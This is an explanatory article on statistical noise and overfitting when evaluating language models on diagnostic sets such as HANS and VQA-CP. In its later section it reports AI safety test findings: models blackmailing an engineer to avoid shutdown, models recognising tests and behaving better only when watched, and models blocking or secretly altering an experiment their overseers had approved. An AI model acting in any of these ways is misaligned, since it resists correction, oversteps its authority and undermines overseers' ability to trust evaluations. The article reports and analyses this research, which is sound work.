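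The algebra for the variance of an average gives its size. Suppose that a test has k templates with m examples each, and that a given model gets a proportion p of such examples right. Suppose also that its results on two examples have a correlation of r if they come from the same template and 0 otherwise. Each example then has a variance of p(1−p) and a covariance of r × p(1−p) with each of the m−1 others from its template, so:

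Var(Acc) = [p(1−p) / (k × m)] × [1 + (m−1)r]

The first bracket is the usual variance formula for independent examples. The second is the factor by which clustering inflates that variance, which survey statisticians call the design effect. Dividing the number of examples by the design effect gives the effective number, which is how many independent examples would provide as much information.

HANS has k = 30 groups of m = 1,000 examples. If the correlation within a group, r, is 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 999 × 0.1 = 100.9, and the 30,000 examples are equivalent to about 297 independent ones. At 50% accuracy, the standard error is then 2.9 points, rather than the 0.29 calculated by treating all the examples as independent.

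Generating more sentences from the same templates would hardly help, because the effective number of examples can never exceed k/r, a limit that only new templates can raise. With 10,000 examples per template, the effective number would still be just under 300.

The assumed value of 0.1 is probably low. In the 100-copy study, mean accuracy on the non-entailment subcases ranged from 0% to 45%. That spread corresponds to a correlation of about 0.2 within a subcase, which would make the 15,000 non-entailment examples about as informative as 75 independent ones. When comparing two models, testing both on the same examples cancels part of this uncertainty.

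### The case for keeping the sets

Zhou and colleagues think the instability is inevitable when imperfect models are tested on many similar examples, and they doubt that a small change to the data or the model would remove it. They still recommend these sets as evaluation tools. Jordan's finding supports that recommendation, since variation that reflects real differences between models is worth knowing about. The range from 0% to 66% on subject-object swaps, which no single score could have revealed, shows that fine-tuning BERT on MNLI does not determine whether it learns to tell subjects from objects.

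Zhou and colleagues also ask researchers to report the two parts of the variance separately. The single-example part measures how steady a model's individual answers are, and researchers can compare it across models. A large covariance part suggests that the model treats many of the examples alike and may be exploiting something they have in common.

In the longer term, they want diagnostic sets with more varied vocabulary and grammar. This would lower the covariance, but each added variation would also bring in another possible explanation for a failure. Researchers can attribute a failure on HANS to one particular shortcut because its examples are uniform. Results on the natural text in EQUATE are stable, so a diagnostic set can avoid the instability, though natural examples are harder to control.

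### What varies in large prompted models

Evaluators now usually test a large language model by giving it written instructions (a prompt), without fine-tuning it. There is then no fine-tuning seed to vary, and pretraining a large model again with a new seed costs too much. The score can still change for other reasons.

Sampling is one reason the score changes. A language model normally picks each word at random according to the probabilities it has calculated, so it may answer the same question differently when asked again. Wang compared many pairs of models on many tests and found that this noise usually exceeded the noise from the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models' scores must differ by about 11 points for the difference to be statistically significant if evaluators ignore that both models answered the same problems. Comparing the models problem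 by problem and averaging over repeated answers lowers this threshold to between 2 and 4 points.

Sampling noise would be a minor problem for HANS. The model draws each answer separately, so luck on one example does not carry over to the next, and sampling adds only to the single-example part of the variance. Wang notes that this independence does not hold for training seeds. Even if a model answered every example by tossing a coin, its score would have a standard deviation of only 0.29 points. Sampling noise also seems to be falling, since *CyclicJudge* (2026) found that more capable models varied less when they answered the same questions again.

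Changing the wording of the prompt has an effect more like that of a new training seed, because one prompt applies to every example. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, makes this precise. Leaving out smaller sources of error, the variance of an average score over N questions and V prompts is:

Var(score) = (question variance)/N + (prompt variance)/V + (interaction variance)/(N × V)

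The interaction term covers prompts that help with some questions and hurt with others. With a single prompt (V = 1), adding questions to the test doesn't reduce the prompt variance. Messing showed in simulations that the usual 95% confidence intervals, which ignore this term, contain the true value less often as the number of questions grows.

Measurements of the prompt effect differ widely. Messing tried four wordings on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, and average accuracy moved only between 83.9% and 85.3%. The prompt terms made up 2.7% of the variance, though their share would rise with the number of questions. *Brittlebench* (2026) reports that changes to the input that preserved its meaning lowered performance on widely used benchmarks by up to about 21% and accounted for up to half of the variance in performance. Messing also cites a 2024 study in which formatting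 alone produced a spread of 76 points. All of Messing's wordings kept the same answer format, which may be one reason they made so little difference.

The prompt probably has a large effect on HANS scores. A prompt that makes a model slightly more likely to answer "entailment" would push it toward the same wrong answer on all 15,000 non-entailment examples. Madaan and colleagues improved performance on HANS by including a single worked example in the prompt, which is consistent with a large effect.

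Developers who train their own models can also compare neighbouring checkpoints from one run to see which tests are likely to be unstable, which takes less computation than training the model again. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) found that the accuracy of models with a billion parameters on ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, varied over a range of 1.7 points within the last 30 checkpoints of training. They then trained ten such models with different starting weights and ten with different data orders. Benchmarks whose scores varied more between late checkpoints also tended to vary more between runs (R² of 0.82 for starting weights and 0.86 for data order).

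Averaging a score over several late checkpoints also made it more useful. Heineman and colleagues used small models to predict which of two training datasets would produce the better large model. Averaging scores over checkpoints for both the small and the large models raised the share of correct predictions from 68.9% to 71.3% for the 30-task average. The gain is modest because averaging within one run does not remove the differences between runs.

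Score differences between training runs can be real in pretrained language models too. Wang compared models that differed only in their training seed. On Natural Questions, a question-answering test, more pairs differed significantly than chance would produce, but on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, fewer did.

A released model comes from one training run. An evaluator can measure how steady that model is on HANS by varying the prompt and repeating the questions. But if the model does better than a rival, the evaluator cannot tell whether the cause is the developer's method or a lucky training run.

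## Can a model be trained to pass without learning the general skill?

Besides a better method or a lucky training run, a higher score can come from training data that includes examples resembling the test. A model can learn what those examples have in common and pass without getting any better at the task. Zhou and colleagues warned about this kind of overfitting. Other researchers have checked for it by training models on examples like those in a diagnostic set, then testing them on examples that differ in a known way.

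### Training on HANS-like examples

McCoy and colleagues did this in the paper that introduced HANS. They generated 30,000 new examples of the same 30 subcases, none of them identical to a HANS example, and added them to the MNLI training set, which made it about 8% larger. They then retrained all four models. Accuracy on the non-entailment half of HANS changed as follows:

| Model | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
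|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 1% → 26% | 2% → 74% | 3% → 100% |
| ESIM | 1% → 100% | 2% → 100% | 1% → 100% |
| SPINN | 2% → 90% | 6% → 100% | 11% → 100% |
| BERT | 16% → 100% | 4% → 100% | 16% → 100% |

No model scored below 92% on the entailment examples, so the models had not simply switched to answering "non-entailment".

DA scored 100% on the constituent examples even though it ignores word order. The right answer in those examples depends on a particular word, such as "if", "or" or "probably", so a model can get them right by learning which words go with which label, without learning any grammar. DA cannot tell "The doctor visited the lawyer" from "The lawyer visited the doctor", and its lexical overlap score stayed low. DA's accuracy on MNLI fell from 72.4% to 66.0% in the same experiment.

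The other models may have scored almost perfectly because they learned how a sentence's structure affects what it implies, or because they memorised 30 sentence patterns and the label for each.

### Withholding some sentence types

To separate these explanations, McCoy and colleagues ran five more experiments with each model. Each time they left six of the 30 subcases out of the added training data and tested the model on those six. For six kinds of sentence, they withheld the entailed and the non-entailed version together. BERT's accuracy on these, first with MNLI alone and then with the other HANS-like examples added, was:

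| Withheld sentence type | Non-entailed version | Entailed version |
|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrases ("The judge behind the manager saw…") | 25% → 97% | 100% → 100% |
| Relative clauses ("The actors that danced saw…") | 18% → 84% | 99% → 100% |
| Adverbs ("Probably…" / "Certainly…") | 8% → 84% | 100% → 96% |
| Clause under a verb ("said that…" / "remembered that…") | 22% → 98% | 99% → 43% |
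| Main clause after "unless…" / "although…" | 0% → 17% | 100% → 97% |
| Clause introduced by "unless" / "because" | 50% → 100% | 100% → 3% |

The first three rows are good evidence of real learning. BERT's training included no HANS-like examples with these adverbs, but after the extra training it usually treated "probably" and "certainly" differently. It must already have encoded some information about the two words, and the added examples trained it to use that information.

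In the last row, BERT learned a new shortcut. It answered "non-entailment" to nearly every example with an opening clause. That answer is right for "Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor → The senators ran" but wrong when the sentence opens with "because". Scores on the non-entailed examples alone would have looked like perfect transfer.

The models failed most clearly on passive sentences. In one experiment, the training data included non-entailed passives but no entailed ones such as "The authors were supported by the tourists → The tourists supported the authors". BERT got 0% of the entailed passives right, although it had got them all right after training on MNLI alone. McCoy and colleagues think it had learned that a passive premise means "non-entailment". When they instead withheld the non-entailed passives and kept the entailed ones, BERT got 0% of the non-entailed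 passives right. The other three models also scored 0% in both experiments.

BERT's accuracy across all the withheld subcases averaged 56% on non-entailed examples and 73% on entailed ones, or about 64% overall. Its average on HANS was 55% after training on MNLI alone and 100% when the added data covered every subcase. Most of the 45-point gain therefore depended on training on the subcase itself. The comparison is harsh, because withholding only the entailed passives leaves training data in which every HANS-like passive has the same label. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

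McCoy and colleagues also tested BERT on comparisons that Dasgupta and colleagues had published in 2018. HANS contains no comparisons and uses different vocabulary. In one of the 2018 pairs, the premise is that a cat is not nastier than a dog, with a few words describing each animal. The hypothesis swaps the animals and does not follow. Training on HANS-like examples raised BERT's accuracy on non-entailed pairs from 28% to 73% for short sentences, but only from 26% to 33% for long ones. BERT got all the entailed pairs right before and after this training.

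The gain on short sentences shows that BERT learned something that applies beyond the 30 templates. But BERT gained less on long sentences, even though the same reasoning works at any length, so its new skill was partly tied to a superficial feature of the training examples. McCoy and colleagues suspect that the gain was smaller because most HANS sentences are short.

### Inoculation by fine-tuning

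If a model improves on a diagnostic set after seeing a few of its examples, what was wrong with the model before? Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, proposed a procedure for answering this. The name compares the examples to a vaccine, a small exposure that protects against a disease. The procedure has three steps:

1. Train a model on an ordinary dataset, then measure its accuracy on the ordinary test set and on the diagnostic set. The difference is the performance gap.
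2. Continue training the model on a small number of diagnostic examples. Stop when its accuracy on ordinary validation data has not improved for five passes through the training examples.
3. Measure its accuracy again on the ordinary test set and on diagnostic examples that it has not seen.

Liu and colleagues describe three outcomes, and found all of them when they tried five of the Naik stress tests and Adversarial SQuAD:

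| Diagnostic accuracy | Ordinary accuracy | Their interpretation | Where they found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises to close the gap | Stays high | The original training data lacked variety | Word overlap, negation |
| Unchanged | Unchanged | The model has a basic weakness | Spelling errors, length mismatch |
| Any result | Falls | The two datasets conflict, for example in their labels or accidental patterns | Numbers, Adversarial SQuAD |

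On both the word overlap and negation tests, ESIM closed more than 90% of the gap with only 100 examples, less than 0.03% of the size of the MNLI training set. These are best-case figures because Liu and colleagues reported results for the learning rate that gave the highest diagnostic score.

A hundred examples are too few to teach a model much about language, but they may be enough to teach it to ignore "and true is true", since every example in the word overlap test contains that phrase. The model could still rely on shared words whenever the phrase is absent. Closing the gap therefore shows only that a model can learn to pass the test, which makes the test a poor benchmark.

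The numerical test shows this even more clearly. Naik and colleagues had concluded from it that the model could not reason about quantities, yet ESIM closed the whole gap after 100 examples. Liu and colleagues looked for an explanation and found that three rules, applied in order, solve most of the test:

1. If neither sentence contains "more than" or "less than", answer "contradiction". This is right for all 1,235 examples it covers.
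2. If the hypothesis contains one of these phrases, answer "neutral". This is right for 2,532 of 2,664.
3. If only the premise contains one, answer "entailment". This is right for 2,466 of 3,697.

Together the rules get 6,233 of the 7,596 examples right, or 82%, without using any numbers. The model Naik and colleagues tested scored 21%. That low score revealed a problem, but a later model could score 82% without having learned any arithmetic. ESIM's accuracy on ordinary MNLI examples also fell substantially after it was trained on the numerical examples, as one would expect if it had learned rules that hold only in the stress test.

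Adversarial SQuAD has a similar weakness. The reading comprehension model BiDAF closed more than 60% of the gap after training on 400 examples, but its score on ordinary questions dropped by about 7%. The misleading sentence always comes last in the paragraph, and Jia and Liang had already shown that a model trained on such examples can learn to ignore the last sentence. Chen and Tanrikulu (*Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation*, 2024) therefore made a version with shuffled sentences to detect models that had learned only this trick. They reported less overfitting when they fine-tuned on the examples where the model's answers had varied most during training.

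### Changing one feature between training and test

Inoculation draws its training and test examples from the same diagnostic set, so a model can pass by learning the set's peculiarities. Rozen, Shwartz and colleagues (2019) extended the method in *Diversify Your Datasets* to check for this. They trained BERT on examples of one kind of inference, then tested it on examples of the same kind that differed in sentence structure, vocabulary or range of numbers.

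One kind of inference was the dative alternation, the choice between "I baked him a cake" and "I baked a cake for him". "The allies have promised to lend Italy some of their land" entails "The allies have promised to lend some of their land to Italy" but contradicts "The allies have promised to lend Italy". The other kind involved comparing numbers. For example, a marriage that lasted more than 7 years also lasted more than 2. Rozen and colleagues turned MNLI sentences into templates by replacing parts of them with slots, then paid crowdworkers to suggest fillers. The 28 dative templates produced 91,000 examples, and the 30 numerical templates produced 602,000.

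After training on MNLI alone, BERT got 50.8% of the dative examples right. It labeled nearly all of them "entailment", so it scored 99.9% on the entailed pairs and 2.3% on the contradictions. It got 39.8% of the numerical examples right and only 1.7% of those whose correct label was "neutral".

Rozen and colleagues first followed the original procedure, but with separate templates for training and testing. Training on 4,000 dative examples raised BERT's accuracy on contradictions to about 90% and lowered its MNLI accuracy by about two points. BERT also seemed to learn the numerical task after 10,000 examples, but its MNLI accuracy fell by 6.5 points. By the criteria of Liu and colleagues, both improvements suggested that BERT was capable of the tasks and that MNLI had lacked suitable examples.

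The varied tests supported that conclusion for datives, with one limit. BERT did about as well on verbs that were missing from the dative training examples as on verbs that appeared in them. It also did well on simple sentences, however complex its training sentences were. But on complex sentences, a model trained on simple sentences did worse than one trained on complex sentences.

Testing BERT on numbers outside its training range reversed the conclusion about whether it had learned the general skill. Rozen and colleagues trained BERT on examples with numbers from 30 to 49. It did much better on new examples in that range than on the same templates with numbers from 60 to 79 or from 200 to 299. On those higher ranges, accuracy stayed below 70% even after 20,000 training examples, and more examples no longer seemed to help. Numbers from 1,000 to 9,999 gave almost the same result as those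 from 200 to 299.

Rozen and colleagues suggest that BERT had mostly memorised particular pairs of numbers. This is plausible, because a range of 20 numbers allows only 400 ordered pairs, so 20,000 examples would repeat each pair about 50 times. Sentence structure mattered much less. After 3,000 examples, changing its complexity between training and test made a difference of at most 3.2 points.

Rozen and colleagues say this contradicts the original inoculation analysis, which would have attributed what now looks like a weakness of the model to the training data. The disagreement is mainly about how to interpret a closed gap. Liu and colleagues had warned that a test like the numerical one probably covers only a specific aspect of the skill. Changing the number range could show which aspect a model had learned, which their procedure could not do.

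### When a few examples improve other constructions

Targeted training can also teach something more general. *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics* (Min, McCoy and colleagues, 2020) compared two explanations for BERT's failures on HANS. BERT may lack the necessary knowledge of grammar, or it may have this knowledge from its earlier training on ordinary text, but MNLI contains too few examples to show that it matters for inference. If the second explanation is correct, training on a small number of examples of one construction should also improve BERT's performance on others.

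They took sentences from MNLI and swapped the subject and object. For example, "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" became the premise, and "16 El Grecos contain this small collection" the hypothesis, with "neutral" as the label. They added 101, 405 or 1,215 such pairs to the training data and fine-tuned BERT 15 times with each amount. Their baseline was the 100 copies of BERT trained on MNLI alone. Average accuracy on non-entailed HANS examples changed as follows:

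| HANS examples | MNLI alone | With swapped pairs added |
|---|---|---|
| All lexical overlap subcases | 28% | 73% |
| Relative clauses | 33% | 83% |
| Prepositional phrases | 41% | 89% |
| "The managers heard the secretary resigned → The managers heard the secretary" | 2% | 50% |

The 73% is for the largest set, but 405 pairs gave much of the benefit. With 101 pairs, BERT got 53% of HANS's own subject-object swaps right, and with 405 it got all of them. MNLI accuracy stayed at 84% throughout. The training sentences came from MNLI, so they did not share HANS's vocabulary or templates. Adding pairs with shuffled words and random labels did not help, so BERT must have used the structure of the swapped sentences.

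This is much better evidence of general learning than the 100% that BERT reached on HANS-like data. Chance is also an unlikely explanation, given the number of runs. The baseline copies varied by 12 points on lexical overlap, but the average gain was 45 points.

However, the gain was modest for most sentences that target the subsequence heuristic. Accuracy on non-entailed passives reached only 13%, and adding passive sentences instead of swapped ones gave just 1%. Min and colleagues conclude that BERT may not have learned enough about passives from ordinary text for a few examples to help. BERT also became less accurate on examples where shared words do indicate entailment.

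The pattern of gains also allows a narrower interpretation, that BERT learned to predict entailment less often when the object of the premise becomes the subject of the hypothesis. This happens in the training pairs, in "The judge behind the manager saw the doctors → The doctors saw the manager", and in the relative-clause examples. It does not happen in non-entailed passives such as "The senators were helped by the managers → The senators helped the managers", where the subject stays the same. Such a grammatical rule would be useful, but it falls short of understanding who did what to whom. It also does not explain the improvement on "The managers heard the secretary resigned", where no words move.

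### Public tests and current language models

These experimenters knew exactly what they had added to the training data, but developers of current large language models rarely publish their training data, so outsiders can't easily tell whether a particular model has seen the HANS examples. A model trained on a large part of the web may have, because the examples and the code that generates them are on GitHub.

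Removing exact copies of the test from the training data would not be enough to prevent overfitting. None of the 30,000 examples that raised BERT's score to 100% was a copy of a HANS example. But those examples had labels and made up a noticeable share of a small training set. A few copies of HANS would be a tiny part of a large model's training text, and could have a much smaller effect.

A published safety test raises the same problem. In 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, released a study of agentic misalignment, its term for harmful actions that a model takes while working on its own. In the best-known of the study's fictional scenarios, a model learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and finds information it could use to blackmail the engineer. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail up to 96% of the time.

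The longer version of *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports how Anthropic trained models on similar scenarios. The researchers worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, whose initial training had finished before the test became public, so the models could not have read about it. They generated tens of thousands of scenarios in which a model has a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it, and measured how often the trained model did something harmful in three test scenarios involving blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

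Claude Sonnet 4 initially took the harmful action 22% of the time. After training on about 10,000 responses that avoided it, the rate was still 15%. Training on new responses that also discussed the ethical reasons for the decision reduced the rate to about 3%, and roughly tripling the amount of this data reduced it to about 1%.

However, training on these scenarios did not reduce misaligned behaviour on a separate automated assessment that covers a wider range of situations. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much overall. Similarly, in tests with passives, training BERT on one set of patterns produced high scores that did not carry over to another set.

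They got a better result from data that looked less like the test. In these "difficult advice" conversations, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice, so the model itself has no opportunity to do harm. This data matched the best result on the three scenarios with about 1/28 as much text, and the resulting model did better on the wider assessment. The result depended on the quality of the answers. When the team skipped a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles, the rate of harmful actions rose to 19%.

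Both this account and the wider assessment come from Anthropic, which made the models. But the comparison suits the question because it tests the same models on scenarios both like and unlike the training data. The result also fits a difference between released models. Anthropic trained only Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 on the test-like scenarios. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in situations far from its training data it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and the Claude 4.6 models.

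### Recognising the test

A current model can also pass a safety test by recognising it and behaving differently from how it would in real use. Anthropic reports that its models have had a perfect score on the blackmail test since Haiku 4.5. But Anthropic did not publish its full results on an expanded version of the test, according to a passage from Haiku 4.5's system card (the report released with the model) quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. Haiku 4.5 had often stated that it was being tested, and the suite consisted of "many similar variants of three core scenarios", so Anthropic did not trust the results to represent what the model would do in a real situation.

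In Sonnet 4.5, real improvement is hard to separate from the model's ability to recognise tests. Alexa Pan argued that recognising tests seemed to make the model appear better behaved. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* describes an experiment in which Anthropic researchers suppressed patterns of internal activity associated with artificial scenarios. The model then mentioned being tested much less often and in some cases misbehaved more. It still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models, so recognition explains only part of the improvement.

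OpenAI has also acknowledged that awareness of being tested has affected the results of alignment evaluations. In its later report on Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic found that the model's internal activity largely distinguished tests from real use, but that this had only modestly affected its behaviour so far.

Testing models in new scenarios is one way to find out how far the improvement extends. *From 8B to Frontier* (2026), an outside study, tested 22 models in scenarios involving blackmail, espionage and murder, under five sets of instructions. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and three recent Claude models did harm in no more than 1% of cases under each set. Some other models that had seemed safe when tested only on blackmail were dangerous in the other scenarios.

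All three of those scenarios resemble ones that Anthropic had already published. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) built different ones in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*. In one, a model working at an AI company objects to an experiment that the project's leader has approved. Claude Opus 4.5 blocked or altered the experiment without permission in 8 of 20 runs, Opus 4.6 in 13 and Opus 4.8 in 5, although all three models told the team what they had done. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered secretly in 11 of 20 runs. Lynch and colleagues warn against using these counts to rank models, because they searched for scenarios that would produce failures and refined this one mainly against Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

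## What happens when researchers select models by the score?

Lynch and colleagues searched for scenarios that would make models fail, whereas researchers developing a new training method usually keep the test fixed and search for a model that does well on it. They may train with several seeds, save many checkpoints and try a range of hyperparameters (settings that stay fixed during training, such as the strength of a penalty), then report the version with the highest score. That score is biased upwards because they used it to choose the model, even though no test example enters the training data.

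To avoid selecting models by their test scores, researchers usually compare them on a validation set, a separate set of labelled examples, and run the test only once, at the end. But diagnostic sets often come without a validation set, as Zhou and colleagues point out, and accuracy on MNLI's validation data is a poor guide to diagnostic scores. Researchers must then choose with almost no guidance or use the test score itself.

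### Choosing checkpoints on the diagnostic set

Zhou and colleagues measured how much this kind of selection can raise a score. They split each diagnostic set in two, used 80% of the examples to choose a checkpoint of BERT, and tested it on the other 20%. For comparison, they also tested the checkpoint with the best MNLI validation accuracy. The table gives the mean accuracy over several runs, with the standard deviation between runs in brackets:

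| Diagnostic set | Checkpoint chosen on MNLI | Checkpoint chosen on the diagnostic set |
|---|---|---|
| HANS | 61.6% (1.57) | 64.3% (1.51) |
| Numerical stress test | 41.1% (3.49) | 48.2% (2.64) |
| Word overlap stress test | 59.9% (0.88) | 66.0% (2.70) |
| EQUATE, synthetic | 41.3% (3.19) | 47.6% (1.86) |
| SNLI-hard | 80.9% (0.33) | 81.0% (0.52) |

Selecting models by the score raised the mean by 2.7 points on HANS and 7.1 on the numerical test, although the training method and data were the same. The mean hardly changed on SNLI-hard, whose examples come from an ordinary test set. Zhou and colleagues tested whether better selection would make the results more stable, but it did so on only some sets, and the standard deviation tripled on word overlap.

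Zhou and colleagues attached their footnote against benchmark scores to this experiment. A paper that reported 64.3% on HANS would seem to have improved on one that reported 61.6%, even if both used exactly the same method to train BERT.

The 20% of examples used for testing played no part in the selection, so the gain is not just luck with particular examples. However, a random split of HANS puts sentences from every template into both parts, so success on the 20% does not show whether the selected models would do well on other constructions. The experiment shows that selection raises the score, but the claim that these sets are easy to overfit also requires that the broader skill stays the same, which the experiment does not test.

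### The best of 20 runs

Choosing among seeds has a similar effect, and its size is easy to calculate. Suppose that a laboratory trains a model n times and reports only the best run. If the scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the best score is on average:

E(best) = μ + cₙ × σ, where cₙ = n × ∫ z φ(z) Φ(z)ⁿ⁻¹ dz

Here φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ is the probability of a value below z. The multiplier cₙ is 1.16 for 5 runs, 1.54 for 10, 1.87 for 20 and 2.51 for 100.

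The best of 20 runs of the smaller BERT will beat the average by about 1.87 standard deviations, which is 2.8 points on HANS (1.87 × 1.51) and 0.45 on MNLI (1.87 × 0.24). The effect is much larger on the non-entailed lexical overlap examples, where the 100 copies of BERT averaged 28% with a standard deviation of 12 points. The best of 20 copies would score about 50%.

Testing the chosen run on new examples would not reveal the problem. By Jordan's argument, only the covariance share of the gain would carry over to new examples from the same source. That share is about 0.2 of the 0.45 points on MNLI (0.45 × 0.16² / 0.24²) and nearly all of the 2.8 points on HANS.

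The chosen run is better at HANS than the others, but selecting it doesn't improve the training method. The expected score after retraining with a new seed is still the mean across runs. Selecting the best run makes sense for someone who wants to use that particular model on sentences like those in HANS. It is misleading in a paper about a training method, because readers will expect the method to give them the same score.

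### VQA-CP and Goodhart's law

Visual question answering shows what can happen when a whole field selects models on the test. In this task, a model answers a question about an image, usually by choosing from more than 1,000 candidate answers. Models can often guess the answer without the image. For example, the answer to most questions of the form "Is there a ... in the image?" is "yes".

VQA-CP tests whether models rely on such guesses. The "CP" stands for "changing priors". Its builders sorted the questions in an existing dataset, VQA v2, into 65 types by their first few words. They grouped examples with the same question type and answer, then randomly assigned whole groups to the training set or the test set. They also made sure that most words in the test questions appeared in the training questions. As a result, an answer that is common for one type of question in training tends to be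 rare in the test. In an example from Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer's *Don't Take the Easy Way Out* (2019), the most common answer to "What sport..." questions is "tennis" in the training set and "skiing" in the test set.

Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020), in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, found three bad practices in the research that used VQA-CP:

1. Almost all the methods relied on knowing how the dataset was built. The answer frequencies in the test are roughly the inverse of those in training, so a method can gain accuracy by pushing the model away from common training answers.
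2. Almost all researchers selected models on the test set, because VQA-CP has no official validation set.
3. To check that a method did no harm on ordinary questions, researchers usually retrained the model on VQA v2. The answers there are more evenly balanced, so pushing the model away from the common ones has less effect and the harm is hard to see.

To show how much these practices could inflate a score, Teney and colleagues built some deliberately useless methods. One picks an answer at random, according to how often each answer occurs for that type of question in the training set. An inverted version favours the answers that are rarest in training. Neither looks at the image. Another method takes a standard trained model and always discards its top answer. Accuracy on the test was:

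| Method | Yes/no | Number | Other | All test questions | All held-out training questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random answers | 25.9% | 9.3% | 2.6% | 10.4% | 37.6% |
| Random answers, inverted | 83.3% | 49.3% | 0.0% | 31.8% | 24.4% |
| Standard model | 43.0% | 12.2% | 44.0% | 38.8% | 64.7% |
| Standard model, top answer discarded | 82.4% | 27.6% | 22.3% | 40.6% | 30.9% |

The inverted random answers beat every published method in Teney and colleagues' comparison on yes/no and number questions, where the best published results were 72.8% and 31.1%. The last column gives accuracy on 8,000 questions that they held out of the training set, and it shows the drop in accuracy that retraining on VQA v2 had hidden.

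A fourth method shows what selection does to a more realistic model. It adds copies of the training questions paired with random images, and penalises the model for giving the right answer when the image provides no evidence for it. A hyperparameter sets the strength of the penalty, and a strength of 12 gave the best overall test score, 55.4%, ahead of the best published result of 52.0%. But accuracy on the held-out training questions fell from 64.7% to 54.2%, and accuracy on the "other" questions, which are the hardest to guess, was 44.2%, almost the same as without the penalty. A strength of 5 gave 59.3% on the held-out questions and 46.0% on the "other" questions, so choosing by the overall test score picked the model that was worse on both. If Teney and colleagues had only retrained on VQA v2, the drop in accuracy from the stronger penalty would have looked like 2.7 points instead of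 10.5.

They present the case as an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. *Roses Are Red, Violets Are Blue... But Should VQA Expect Them To?* (2020) also criticised researchers for tuning on the VQA-CP test set. *Language Prior Is Not the Only Shortcut* (2022) found that researchers still tuned nearly all methods this way.

Reversing a model's answers is a less effective way to raise its score on HANS, because the three heuristics HANS tests give the right answer on half of the examples. A version of BERT that scores 55% would score 45% with all its answers reversed. But HANS has no official validation set either, and researchers have used its scores in much the same way.

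### Tuning on HANS

Most of these researchers were trying to remove biases that models learn from MNLI. Clark and colleagues first trained a small model on shallow features, such as whether every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise. They then trained BERT in combination with it, so that BERT learned less from examples the small model could already solve. The features closely match the HANS heuristics, so the method, like those for VQA-CP, relies on knowing how the test was built.

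One of Clark and colleagues' four methods, Learned-Mixin+H, has a hyperparameter that they tuned on the test set. They followed earlier work in doing this because they had no suitable validation set, and called it "an important caveat". The method scored 66.2% on HANS, compared with 64.0% for a version without the tuned penalty and 62.4% for ordinary BERT. A simpler method that needed no such tuning scored 69.2%.

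Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2019), in *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*, reported the same method with and without tuning on HANS. Their debiased focal loss reduces the weight of examples that a bias-only model gets right, and the hyperparameter γ controls by how much. They first used the default value of 2. Then, to make a fair comparison with Clark and colleagues, they tried five values and kept the one that did best on HANS:

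| Training | MNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.5% | 61.9% |
| Debiased focal loss, default (γ = 2) | 84.0% | 69.3% |
| Debiased focal loss, tuned on HANS (γ = 3) | 82.8% | 72.0% |

Tuning accounts for 2.7 of the 10.1 points gained on HANS, and luck probably explains only part of this. Each HANS figure is an average of four runs, and the runs with γ = 3 had a standard deviation of 1.4 points, so the standard error is about 0.7. If all five values of γ were equally good and equally variable, the best would beat a typical one of the others by only about 1 point. The rest is probably a real trade-off, since stronger debiasing raised the HANS score but lowered the MNLI score by 1.2 points, a loss that selecting by HANS alone ignores.

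Ghaddar, Langlais and colleagues (2021), in *End-to-End Self-Debiasing Framework for Robust NLU Training*, also tuned their method on HANS and two other diagnostic sets, and listed four earlier papers that had tuned on such sets. They acknowledged that this was "not ideal", because it assumes some knowledge of the tests. To partly address this, they used the same settings for all three tasks, which makes it harder to fit the peculiarities of any one test. Several other settings worked about equally well. Their method scored 71.2% on HANS, 1.5 points above the best earlier result in their table. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues had gained more than that from tuning alone.

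Refusing to tune on HANS can lead researchers to select a model that does worse on it. In *Using Focal Loss to Fight Shallow Heuristics*, Rajič, Stresec and colleagues (2022) trained BERT for up to ten passes through MNLI and kept the version that did best on MNLI's mismatched validation set. With ordinary training, this version scored 52.2% on HANS, while BERT scored 64.8% without this early-stopping rule. The 12.6-point difference came only from the decision about when to stop, and it is larger than the whole gain that Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues reported.

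Rajič and colleagues were testing a version of focal loss without a bias-only model, and the stopping rule also changed how much it appeared to help. The best setting raised the HANS score by 7.3 points with early stopping and by 0.5 points without it. For their comparison with other papers, they dropped early stopping and used HANS itself to choose the setting, because they had no other data that resembled HANS.

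Their results also show that selecting models by average accuracy can reward the wrong change. With early stopping and the strongest setting, BERT's average on HANS rose from 52.2% to 56.2%. But BERT had mostly switched its default answer from entailment to non-entailment. Its accuracy fell from over 99% to about 20% on entailed examples and rose from 5% to 93% on non-entailed ones.

*An Investigation of Critical Issues in Bias Mitigation Techniques* (2021) made a wider comparison of seven algorithms for removing bias, all tested with the same network and the same rule for choosing hyperparameters. Its results also depended heavily on which data it used for tuning.

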